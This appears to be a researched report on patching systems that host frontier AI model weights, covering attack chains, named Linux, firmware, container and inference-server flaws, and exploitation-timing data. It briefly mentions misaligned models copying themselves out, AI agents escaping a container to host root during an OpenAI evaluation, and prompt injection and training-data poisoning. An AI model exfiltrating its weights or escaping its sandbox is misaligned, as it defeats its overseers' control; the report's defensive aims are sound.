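# Vulnerability management and patching for systems that host frontier model weights

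## How a software flaw can lead to stolen weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. They hold nearly everything the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches the best of its time, fill terabytes of storage, but they are still files, and a person who gains enough control of a computer that holds them can copy them. One way to gain that control is through a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a defect in software, firmware or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and a patch is a change to the software or firmware that removes the flaw. Vulnerability management is the routine work of learning about flaws, deciding which matter most and patching every machine that needs it.

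*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into making a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. According to RAND, the thief would then need only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and computing power to run the model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

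### Where the weights sit

Copies of a model's weights usually exist in several places. During training, the system saves snapshots (checkpoints) to a storage cluster so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. To run the model, a server loads a checkpoint into its ordinary memory (host memory), then into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A company with many customers does this on many inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests. Researchers also need access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, lists four kinds of work that require direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how the weights produce the model's behaviour).

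Encrypting the files on disk helps if someone steals the disk, but it helps much less if an attacker controls the running machine, because the weights are normally unencrypted while the chips compute with them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want accelerators that can block access even from the server they are plugged into.

A weight host is any machine that stores the weights, loads them into memory, or controls a machine that does either. The definition includes a job scheduler or an administrator's console that holds no weights but can command every server that does.

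### An attack in four steps

Weight hosts seldom face the open internet, so an attacker usually has to take several steps to reach one. The first is to get code running inside the organisation, perhaps on a public web server or, through a browser flaw, on an employee's laptop. That code tends to have few permissions, so the second step is to gain more, ideally those of root, the account that can do anything on a Linux machine. *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes how attackers can do this by exploiting a programming error, often in the operating system itself, to bypass the permission levels that restrict their code. If the code is running inside a container (a walled-off environment that shares the host's operating system), the attacker also has to break out of it. The third step is to cross the internal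 network to a weight host, either through a flaw in a service it runs or by logging in with captured credentials, and then copy the weights.

Patches can block the first three steps when those steps depend on flaws. MITRE ATT&CK's *Update Software* lists the techniques that updates counter, including exploiting flaws in public-facing applications, browsers and remote services, escalating privileges, and escaping from a container to its host. It has no entry for sending data out. By that stage the attacker already has permission to read the files, and the vendor has no defect left to fix.

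According to RAND, the intruders who breached the password manager LastPass first exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had issued a patch for the flaw more than two years earlier. The intruders installed a keylogger, a program that records what a person types, and then used the employee's own password to reach sensitive company material. Installing the patch would have stopped them at the start. Once they had the password, updating the company's servers would have done little to keep them out, because they could log in with genuine credentials.

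*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that real campaigns typically chain several techniques, in sequence or in parallel. A fix that blocks one step stops a sequential attack, but an attacker using parallel techniques may have another route. RAND also counts the size of the weights as an advantage for defenders, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or prevent. That is only true if somebody is watching or the network limits the flow, since a terabyte crosses a one-gigabit-per-second link in a little over two hours.

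### The life of one flaw

Copy Fail, the nickname of a Linux flaw from the spring of 2026, is an example where most of the stages a vulnerability goes through can be dated. It belongs to the second step above because it lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine become root.

The flaw affected most versions of Linux released since 2017. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, reported it to the Linux security team on 23 March 2026. An AI-assisted scanning tool had helped to find it, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. According to a campus security notice from UCLA (2026), Linux developers added the patch to the main source code on 1 April, the flaw received its public identifier, CVE-2026-31431, on 22 April, and public disclosure followed on 29 April. A working exploit was on the internet within 24 hours, and by 30 April there were reports of real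 attacks. On 1 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) recorded. The Canadian agency also warned that the flaw is more serious when an attacker first uses another flaw to run code on the system remotely.

The last stage, installation on every machine, has no date. Most organisations get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu, which builds and tests its own packages, and Tenable noted that some major distributors had not yet shipped updates when the exploit was already public. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that Ubuntu's stopgap on disclosure day was to switch off the affected component. This is a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm a flaw can do without removing it. To release the fix itself, Ubuntu's kernel team brought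 a release cycle forward to 3 May (*Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*, 2026). Ubuntu was still issuing kernel packages with the fix on 19 May (security notice *USN-8277-1*, 2026), and each machine had to be rebooted before the fix took effect.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before a patch exists, and an n-day is a flaw whose patch is out but which some systems have not installed. Copy Fail could be called either, depending on which patch release is counted. Time to exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation. For Copy Fail, it was about 29 days if counted from the patch in the main Linux source, which makes the flaw an n-day. But Ubuntu administrators still had no repaired kernel to install on 30 April, and the time to exploit was negative if counted from Ubuntu's own release.

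Defenders can also measure patch latency and the exposure window. Patch latency is the number of days from a patch's release to its installation, on one machine or on the whole fleet. The exposure window is the period in which an exploit exists and a machine is still vulnerable to it. An Ubuntu server that went without the stopgap and got its new kernel on 19 May had an exposure window of nearly three weeks. These dates describe Linux users in general, and none comes from an AI company.

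### Four routes to running unauthorised code

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could try to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Patching bears most directly on the category "running unauthorized code", which includes four of them.

An attacker's easiest route is to exploit software whose owner has not installed an existing patch. By 2018, the makers of the SamSam ransomware had reportedly earned $5.9 million using flaws made public between 2010 and 2012. Patching closes this route, but each machine must be patched separately.

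Attackers can also exploit reported flaws that the vendor has not fixed, or has fixed only in part. Microsoft took months to repair ProxyNotShell, a flaw in its mail server, while attackers were exploiting it on a large scale. PixieFail, a set of flaws in firmware code that many vendors share, became public before all of them had produced their own fixes. Patching protects only partly against such flaws, because an operator who installs every update on the day it appears is still exposed until the vendor releases a complete fix.

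The third route is the individual zero-day. RAND uses the term more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. It cites market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, and a median of five years between an exploit developer finding such a flaw and an outsider finding it. The fourth route is access to zero-days at scale, which is mostly limited to states. RAND gives the example of a Chinese law that, by its account, requires people who find flaws to tell the state before they tell the vendor. RAND treats this route separately because it requires a different kind of defence. Monitoring software and a few layers of protection may stop an attacker with two zero-days but fail against one with fifty. Patching does not help against either route until someone finds the flaw and the vendor ships a fix. The flaw is then an n-day, and the speed of patching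 begins to matter.

The other eight categories include stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins, and patching helps against only some of them. Still, RAND's lead author, Nevo, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that software flaws "drive a major portion of data intrusions", but gives no figure.

### Who the attackers are

How far patching helps depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5:

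- OC1 is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000.
- OC2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3 is a criminal group on the scale of ten professionals, several months and $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have less money and skill but real access.
- OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state-backed institution, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million.
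- OC5 is a top-priority operation by the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND then asked experts how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counted as a success if it made real progress towards the weights, even if other steps remained. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points.

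| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch exists but not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Reported, not fully patched | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

These scores are rounded judgements, not measurements. A missing patch scores at least as high as any other route in every column, and it is the only route that gives amateurs (OC1) roughly even odds. Without it, OC1 attackers have few workable options, while OC4 and OC5 still have three routes that score 4 or 5. Based on these scores, prompt patching should stop a good share of weak attackers but only inconvenience the strongest ones.

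The amateurs' score of 3 is probably too low by now. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, on hacking exercises from an earlier RAND study. Nearly all the participants in that study had failed the harder exercises, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. Using models available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The exercises had no defenders, so the results overstate what the agent could do against a defended system, but an unpatched server that nobody is watching offers much the same conditions. The researchers think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

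RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker classes. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 attackers. RAND is more cautious about SL5, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach. Under RAND's benchmarks, software updates become more frequent from SL1 to SL3, and the new software measure at SL4 is to reduce the amount of software an attacker can reach, which fits the pattern in the table. Thiergart and colleagues also count a developer's own misaligned models, which might try to copy themselves out, as "a distinct form of insider threat".

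### Why theft differs from an outage

A company can't revoke stolen weights as it can a stolen password, and they will run on any suitable hardware for as long as someone keeps a copy. Patching the flaw after the theft keeps out later attackers but doesn't recover what was taken. The theft may also go unnoticed for a long time, because the company still has its model and everything runs as before. An outage, by contrast, costs money by the hour but ends when operators restart the service or restore it from a backup, and customers come back.

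The developer also cannot see what people do with a stolen model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that when developers deliberately publish weights, users can run the models on their own machines, which limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse. It mentions that the French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A thief could release stolen weights the same way. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but the model can still help with any harm it could help with when it was stolen.

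According to RAND's 2024 report, the weights of at least one model, and possibly two, have leaked while the model was near the frontier, and the loss is permanent. The report cites press coverage of leaks from Meta and Mistral. Both leaks seem to have started with people who already had the files legitimately, so they show that a leak can't be undone but provide little evidence of how often software flaws cause leaks.

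## Known flaws in the machines and software that run frontier models

Researchers have found serious flaws in nearly every layer of software on a weight host, from the firmware on its circuit boards to the Python code that turns a user's request into an answer. AI companies publish little about which products they use, and some write their own inference servers, so the public record covers widely used products rather than any one company's machines.

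| Layer | What a flaw can give an attacker | Who issues the patch | What has to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller and other firmware | Control of the whole server from beneath its operating system | The firmware's maker, then the server's maker | The controller, or for other firmware usually the whole server |
| Hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones | A way from one virtual machine into the host and its other virtual machines | The cloud provider or the Linux distributor | Usually the physical machine |
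| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Root, and with it the host's memory and files | The Linux distributor | Usually the whole server |
| Accelerator driver | Much the same as the kernel, plus the accelerators' memory | The chip maker | Every job on the accelerators, often the whole server |
| Container runtime, which starts and isolates containers | A way out of a container and onto the host | The runtime's developers, or the chip maker for its add-ons | Containers, but seldom the server |
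| Cluster scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines | The power to start jobs on many machines and read whatever those jobs can read | The open-source project or the company behind it | The scheduler's own processes |
| Inference server | The process that has the weights in memory | The open-source project or the chip maker | That process, which must then load the weights again |
| Python libraries | The same access as the program that uses them | Many separate groups of maintainers | Every program that uses the library |

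An attacker who takes over the inference server's process can copy the weights from its memory, so a thief who wants one model may not need the broader control that flaws in lower layers give. Flaws in the kernel or the container runtime matter most when the attacker starts elsewhere on the same machine, for example in a researcher's experiment.

Vendors and public databases rate the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score describes the flaw in general and does not depend on what a particular machine stores.

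### Beneath the operating system

Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. Administrators use it to switch the server on or reinstall its operating system remotely, and it keeps working when the main machine has crashed. Its firmware is outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources, as Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains. Antivirus and monitoring programs on the server cannot detect what an attacker does on the controller.

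A flaw in MegaRAC, the management-controller firmware made by AMI, became public on 11 March 2025. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, allowed an attacker who could reach the controller over the network to bypass its login. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10. CISA (2025) added it to the KEV catalogue on 25 June, 106 days after disclosure, on evidence of real attacks. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, described it as the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue.

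AMI supplies firmware to server manufacturers, and each manufacturer has to build AMI's fix into its own firmware and release it to operators, much as Ubuntu had to with the Linux fix for Copy Fail. AMD, Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro are among the manufacturers whose servers use MegaRAC, according to Eclypsium. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists 12.7 and 13.5 as the first safe versions of AMI's own firmware, but it also lists products from the storage company NetApp as affected. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns that AMI MegaRAC Vulnerability that enables server takeover* advised operators to ask their server vendor for the patch and to keep the controllers on a separate network.

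An attacker who compromises the controller can also keep access after a clean-up, because reinstalling the operating system does not change the controller's firmware. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that malicious firmware planted in a rented cloud server could remain when the next customer took over the machine. AI developers rent many of their accelerators, so they face this risk from previous tenants they know nothing about.

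Developers who rent virtual machines also depend on the hypervisor, which only the cloud provider can patch. In July 2026 researchers published a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The flaw, called Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), lets code escape from a virtual machine. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists a patch and public exploit code for Januscape, but no attacks.

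### A run of Linux flaws in 2026

Copy Fail had a severity score of only 7.8 because an attacker first needs an account on the machine. Linux developers fixed it in versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. A set of related flaws called Dirty Frag became public eight days after Copy Fail was disclosed. These flaws also let an ordinary user become root, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026).

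The University of Wisconsin–Madison's tracker lists nine vulnerabilities, including Januscape, for the ten weeks from Copy Fail's disclosure to early July, or about one every eight days. All nine had patches and public exploit code, and the university marked two as actively exploited. Few machines need every patch, and operators can combine several in one restart, but a company that restarts its servers once a quarter could have gone the whole ten weeks without installing any of them.

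Another flaw from the same summer, CVE-2026-53362, lets code inside a container escape and become root on the host. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) traces it to a miscalculated length in the kernel's networking code, which makes the kernel write past the end of a block of memory. The flaw became public on 1 July, and Red Hat had released fixes for all its affected products by 14 July. It also offered a workaround of switching off a feature that lets ordinary users create isolated environments. This breaks containers that run without root permissions, so Red Hat told customers who depend on them to install the new kernel instead.

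CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 27 August and gave federal agencies three days to act. In *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*, Smith relays a rare example from inside an AI company, in which AI agents used the flaw to get from a container to root on the host during an internal security evaluation at OpenAI. Smith also notes that distributors copy fixes into older kernels, so a repaired machine may still show an old version number.

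Old flaws also remain useful to attackers. In June 2026 CISA added CVE-2022-0492, another Linux container escape, to the catalogue. Daily Security Review's *CISA Orders Patch for Linux Container Escape CVE-2022-0492* noted that the fix was four years old.

### Where containers meet the accelerators

Programs use an accelerator through its driver, part of which runs inside the kernel, so a flaw in that part can be as serious as a flaw in Linux itself. The accelerator also runs its own firmware. NVIDIA, which makes most AI accelerators, does not publish the source code of this firmware, and its chips accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Operators therefore have to wait for NVIDIA to fix a firmware flaw, whereas they can in principle fix a Linux flaw themselves.

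NVIDIA issues many fixes. GCVE (2025), a public database of flaw records, counted 336 records from the company over 180 days, almost two a day. They cover its whole range of products, and the high count may partly reflect thorough reporting of its own flaws. Each operator still has to read the records and work out which apply to its systems.

Software versions also depend on one another more tightly than in ordinary server software. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running calculations on its chips, has one part in the driver on the host and another in the libraries inside each container. New drivers usually work with old libraries, but new libraries may not work with an old driver. A security fix for an inference server can arrive in a release built on newer CUDA libraries, which may require updating the driver on every host first. NVIDIA offers CUDA Forward Compatibility to ease this by letting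 newer libraries run on an older driver.

That feature was involved in the best-documented incomplete patch in AI infrastructure. Containers cannot normally access a server's accelerators, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects them as each container starts. The toolkit handles the container's files with root permissions on the host, so a flaw in it can let code escape the container. In September 2024, NVIDIA patched such a flaw, CVE-2024-0132, which had a severity score of 9.0. According to The Hacker News (2025), it was a timing error, in which software checks something and then uses it a moment later, when an attacker may have changed it.

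The patch left a gap in the code that handles CUDA Forward Compatibility. *CVE-2025-23359* (Yupeng, 2025), published on 14 February 2025, describes how to exploit it. Every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.3 was vulnerable. Several teams, including the security companies Wiz and Trend Micro, had found the gap independently. In April, Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* described the faulty fix in more detail. For roughly five months, an operator could have installed NVIDIA's patch on the day it came out, recorded the flaw as closed, and still had a toolkit that allowed container escapes.

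In July 2025, five months after the gap became public, Wiz disclosed a separate flaw in the same program, CVE-2025-23266, which also scored 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to the way the toolkit handles hooks, small programs that run as a container starts. A malicious container could use a three-line exploit to become root on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in toolkit version 1.17.8 and in version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container Toolkit+4* (2025). CISA's assessment in the official MITRE record, dated 18 July, noted no exploitation.

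To exploit either flaw, an attacker must get their own container onto the machine. Cloud providers are the most exposed because their business is running other people's containers. An AI company that builds all its own containers is safer, but its researchers also try out software from elsewhere, and an intruder with an employee's password may be able to start a container as that employee.

### A scheduler without a login

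Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, and AI developers use it widely. In November 2023 Anyscale, the company behind it, disclosed five flaws. It fixed four in version 2.8.1 and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, as TechTarget reported. Critics objected that Ray will run a job for anyone who can connect to it. Anyscale replied that the missing login was "a long-standing design decision" and that Ray belongs on a strictly controlled network, according to TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*. It also said it planned to offer authentication in a later version.

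MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign from September 2023 to March 2024, so it began about two months before the disclosure. The victims were in education, cryptocurrency, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, reported thousands of compromised servers in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, but Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Oligo also found that most scanning tools failed to report the flaw because its status was disputed.

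A second campaign followed in November 2025. By then, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand when Oligo discovered the first campaign. The figure does not show how many of those servers attackers took over or how many held anything valuable.

A firewall would have stopped these attacks, as Anyscale argues, because they came from the open internet. On a cluster that holds frontier weights, though, the more likely danger is an intruder who is already on the internal network. If the scheduler accepts jobs from anyone on that network, the intruder can run jobs on the machines that hold the weights. Regular updates don't fix a flaw that the vendor regards as a feature, so the operator has to notice it and put another barrier in front of the scheduler.

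### Inference servers

Inference servers process input from strangers while holding the weights in memory, and most are only a few years old. The flaws researchers have reported in them since 2025 are among the most direct known threats to weights.

In 2025 Wiz found that an attacker with no login could chain together several flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, one of the more established inference servers. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the chain starts with a minor information leak from the part of Triton that runs Python models and can end with complete control of the server. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA on 15 May. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* gives the main flaw a severity of 8.1 and lists Triton 25.07 as the first safe version. The official record appeared on 6 August, nearly twelve weeks after the report, with no sign of exploitation. Wiz named "the theft of valuable AI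 models" as a possible result, as quoted in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*. Judging flaws one at a time can miss this kind of risk, since a team that saw only the small leak might reasonably have delayed fixing it.

vLLM, a popular open-source server, had a similar chain in early 2026. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses in memory, so that an attacker who finds a memory error doesn't know where to aim. When vLLM received an invalid image, it sent back an error message that contained one of those addresses. According to NVD, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The second half of the chain was a memory error in the media libraries that vLLM uses to decode images and video. Kodem's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and warns that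 a malicious video link could give an attacker control of a server that runs video models. Here a fault in a Python program's error handling and a fault in somebody else's decoder, each limited on its own, added up to a takeover. vLLM's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

An operator who moved to 0.14.1 for that reason got another flaw with it. Models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, can include their own Python code, and vLLM has a setting for whether to trust it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* describes how versions from 0.10.1 onward, but before 0.14.0, could run the code without checking that setting. Version 0.14.0 fixed this, but two files for particular models still had the permission written in as "yes". Rapid7 lists the remaining flaw, CVE-2026-4944, as an incomplete fix for two earlier ones, with a severity of 8.8 and version 0.14.1 affected. Red Hat, in assessing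 its own products that include vLLM, noted that the flaw overrode the choice of operators who had explicitly refused outside code.

Another flaw of this kind appeared in June. It let a malicious model run code if the operator had started Python in a mode that skips certain checks, and version 0.22.0 fixed it (NVD, 2026). Between February and June, the minimum safe version of vLLM rose from 0.14.1 to 0.22.0. These releases included new features and new code along with the fixes, and an operator can't easily install the fixes alone. Malicious model files are less of a risk to a company that serves only models it trained itself, unless its researchers test outside models on machines that can also access its own weights.

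SGLang, another open-source server, has had the worst security record of the well-known ones this year. In April 2026 researchers disclosed CVE-2026-5760, a flaw with a severity of 9.8 that let a specially made model file run commands on the server, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, got no response from SGLang's maintainers. It published three more flaws without a patch, then one on 16 July and six on 30 July.

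One of those six flaws lets an attacker steal weights more directly than any other flaw described so far. SGLang can send a model's weights from one machine to another, which is useful when several machines serve the same model. According to CERT/CC, if the operator has not set an access key, anyone who can reach the server over the network can start such a transfer and collect all the weights. The attacker does not need to run code on the server or become root. MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected, and no patch existed when CERT/CC published its warning on 30 July. CERT/CC advised operators to restrict access to the server and disable endpoints they do not use.

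OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) shows a severity of 7.5 for this flaw, lower than for several others in SGLang. The formula assigns the maximum impact for exposing data and none for altering data or interrupting the service. For a company that mainly fears having its model copied, this flaw matters more than those with higher scores, which is one reason severity scores alone are a poor way to rank flaws. The flaw hardly matters to anyone serving a model whose weights are already public.

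### Flaws that spread by copying

In November 2025, before the SGLang flaw of 16 July, Oligo Security reported that inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as vLLM and SGLang, shared a related weakness. The parts of an inference server often run as separate processes that exchange messages. These programs sent the messages through ZeroMQ, a networking library, and unpacked them with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Pickle data can contain instructions that run on unpacking, so an attacker who could get a message to a process that would unpack it could run code on the server.

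Oligo Security found that developers had copied the code from project to project, sometimes line for line. The earliest case it identified was CVE-2024-50050, in Meta's Llama framework. Assessors disagreed about its severity, and The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of 6.3 and 9.3.

Fixing a flaw in the original code does not fix it in projects that copied the code. Each project has to learn of the problem, write its own fix and publish its own vulnerability identifier. A tool that lists a machine's installed packages will not detect a few dozen copied lines. Shared libraries are easier to patch. When a decoder's maintainers fix it, every program that uses the decoder can adopt the same new version, although some programs bundle an old copy and need their own release.

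Eight months after Oligo's report, the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle turned up in another part of SGLang, the subsystem that keeps backups for certain very large models. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes an unprotected network connection through which SGLang unpacked any data it received if the operator had enabled the subsystem. SGLang's maintainers had started to replace pickle with msgpack, a format that carries data without instructions, but pickle was still the default. Another of the flaws from 30 July let dangerous pickle data through a filter meant to block it, because the filter's list of forbidden items was incomplete. Replacing pickle takes longer than filtering it, but developers then don't have to anticipate every harmful input.

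### Weaknesses in the model itself

Most of these flaws are errors in code that a new version can correct. Ray's missing login is an exception only because Ray's maker did not accept that it was an error. Models have weaknesses of another kind. For instance, a model may read a web page containing hidden instructions and follow them as if its user had given them. Someone may also plant material in the training data that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase.

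*A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) sorts such weaknesses into 31 classes. Most arise from the data, the model's design or the way it learns, and many are "only partially patchable". Developers can train a model to resist hidden instructions more often, but they cannot identify a version that is free of the weakness, and it may persist in the next model. Alhajjar and colleagues see the greatest overall risk in training data. They recommend treating many of these weaknesses as permanent and managing them through monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

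A model that only answers questions normally has no access to the files that hold its weights, so tricking it does not give an attacker the weights. An AI agent with permission to run commands is more dangerous, because an attacker who gets hidden instructions in front of it may be able to run code inside the company, which is the first step towards reaching the machines that hold weights. No software update reliably prevents this, so the remedy is to give the agent few permissions and keep it away from those machines.

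Both kinds of problem can arise from a model file. When a malicious file takes over vLLM or SGLang as it loads, the error is in the server, and a patch can remove it. If somebody has poisoned the model's training data, even a server with no flaws will load the file normally, and the model will still misbehave. Alhajjar and colleagues want clear criteria for cataloguing weaknesses of the second kind alongside ordinary software flaws. Without such criteria, a scanner can flag an outdated copy of vLLM but has no catalogue entry to match against a poisoned model.

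## How fast flaws are exploited and how slowly they are patched

Among the flaws that attackers exploited in 2018, the first known attack came an average of 63 days after the patch. This average, called the mean time to exploit, had fallen to -1 day by 2024, and Google estimates -7 days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came an average of a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports these figures. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the yearly report from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, takes the latest figure to mean that exploitation before a patch is now routine.

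The average covers a small and unusual group of flaws, and it counts only the first attack on each. If it applied to flaws in general, an AI company could install every patch within an hour and still be a week late.

### What the average covers

Attackers leave most flaws alone, and the mean time to exploit covers only the flaws they do exploit. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026. Organisations had published more than 67,000 flaws that year by late September, according to CISA, so Google saw attacks on about two in every thousand. Google doesn't see every attack, but counts in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) suggest that even a Luxembourg database drawing on many more sources has evidence of exploitation for just under 1 per cent of its flaws. Defenders therefore can't use the mean to predict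 how soon attackers will exploit a newly published flaw, since attackers will probably never exploit it.

A few extreme values can also shift a mean a long way. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, eight five days after the patch and two 55 days before it. The mean is -7 days, the same as Google's estimate for 2025. Yet a company that installs every patch within four days is safe from attacks on eight of the ten. The median, or middle value, is 5 days, which is the correct figure for those eight flaws.

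Roughly seven in ten of the exploited flaws that Google tracked in 2025 were zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited that year, and Greig gives a total of 127 exploited flaws. Kutscher is therefore right to call early exploitation routine for flaws that Google tracks.

Zero-days made up about the same share of exploited flaws in 2023. An earlier Google study, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, found 97 zero-days among 138 exploited flaws and an average time to exploit of five days. A growing share of zero-days therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in the average from 5 days to -7. Attackers may have been using zero-days for longer before the patch or exploiting n-days sooner after it, and the means alone don't show which.

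Two errors in the dates bias the figures in opposite directions. Victims seldom publish the day an attack began, and some give only the month or quarter, so the true first attack is often earlier than the recorded one, which makes exploitation look slower than it was. But a flaw disclosed in 2025 and first exploited in 2027 can't appear in a report from early 2026. Missing these slow cases, which statisticians call censoring, makes exploitation in any recent year look faster than it was. If Google waited about the same time after each year before calculating its figure, the downward trend should still hold, even if no single value is exact.

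### After the first attack

The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days in internet-facing business software. Other attackers began exploiting them after the patches were released. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before the patch and three more afterwards. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver only after SAP had fixed it.

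In an older study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times.

A flaw with a negative time to exploit is a zero-day for its first victims and an n-day for everyone the attackers reach later. Fast patching helps an AI company only if the company is in the later group, and one with one of the world's most valuable models is more likely than most to be an early target.

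### What open records can show

Google publishes its averages but not the dates behind them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, tried to measure the same thing from public records so that anyone could trace each date to its source. They started with 3,758 flaws that had some evidence of exploitation by 3 November 2026, but only 590 of those also had a dated patch.

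| What the dates show | Flaws | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation date unusable, because a catalogue listed or imported a backlog that day | 135 | – |
| Both dates on the same day, order unknown | 89 | – |
| Patch evidence first | 307 | 188 days |
| Exploitation evidence first | 59 | 7.6 days |

Where the order is known, the patch came before exploitation five times as often as it came after. This appears to contradict Google's counts, in which most exploited flaws are zero-days.

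The reason is that for 475 of the 590 flaws, the exploitation date is the day a catalogue of exploited flaws added an entry. CISA's KEV catalogue is the best known of these catalogues, which defenders use mainly to decide what to fix first. Maintainers add a flaw after somebody has reported an attack, which can be days or years after the attack itself. CISA listed 287 flaws on the day it opened its catalogue in November 2021. The dates of those entries reflect the catalogue's launch, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded such days.

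The study couldn't correct the ordinary delays in the remaining entries. If attackers use a zero-day in March, the vendor patches it in April and a catalogue lists it in May, the records show the patch coming before the exploitation. An unknown number of the 307 must be zero-days of this kind. The study therefore can't show what share of exploited flaws are zero-days, or how long attackers had been exploiting each flaw before it was patched.

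The patch dates can also be late. Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of the 590 dates, and for open-source software the first dated fix is often Red Hat's package, which may appear months after the original project's fix. Late exploitation dates shorten the measured gap and late patch dates lengthen it, so the true gap could be longer or shorter than 7.6 days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe their result as mostly the time from a catalogue listing to a distributor's fix.

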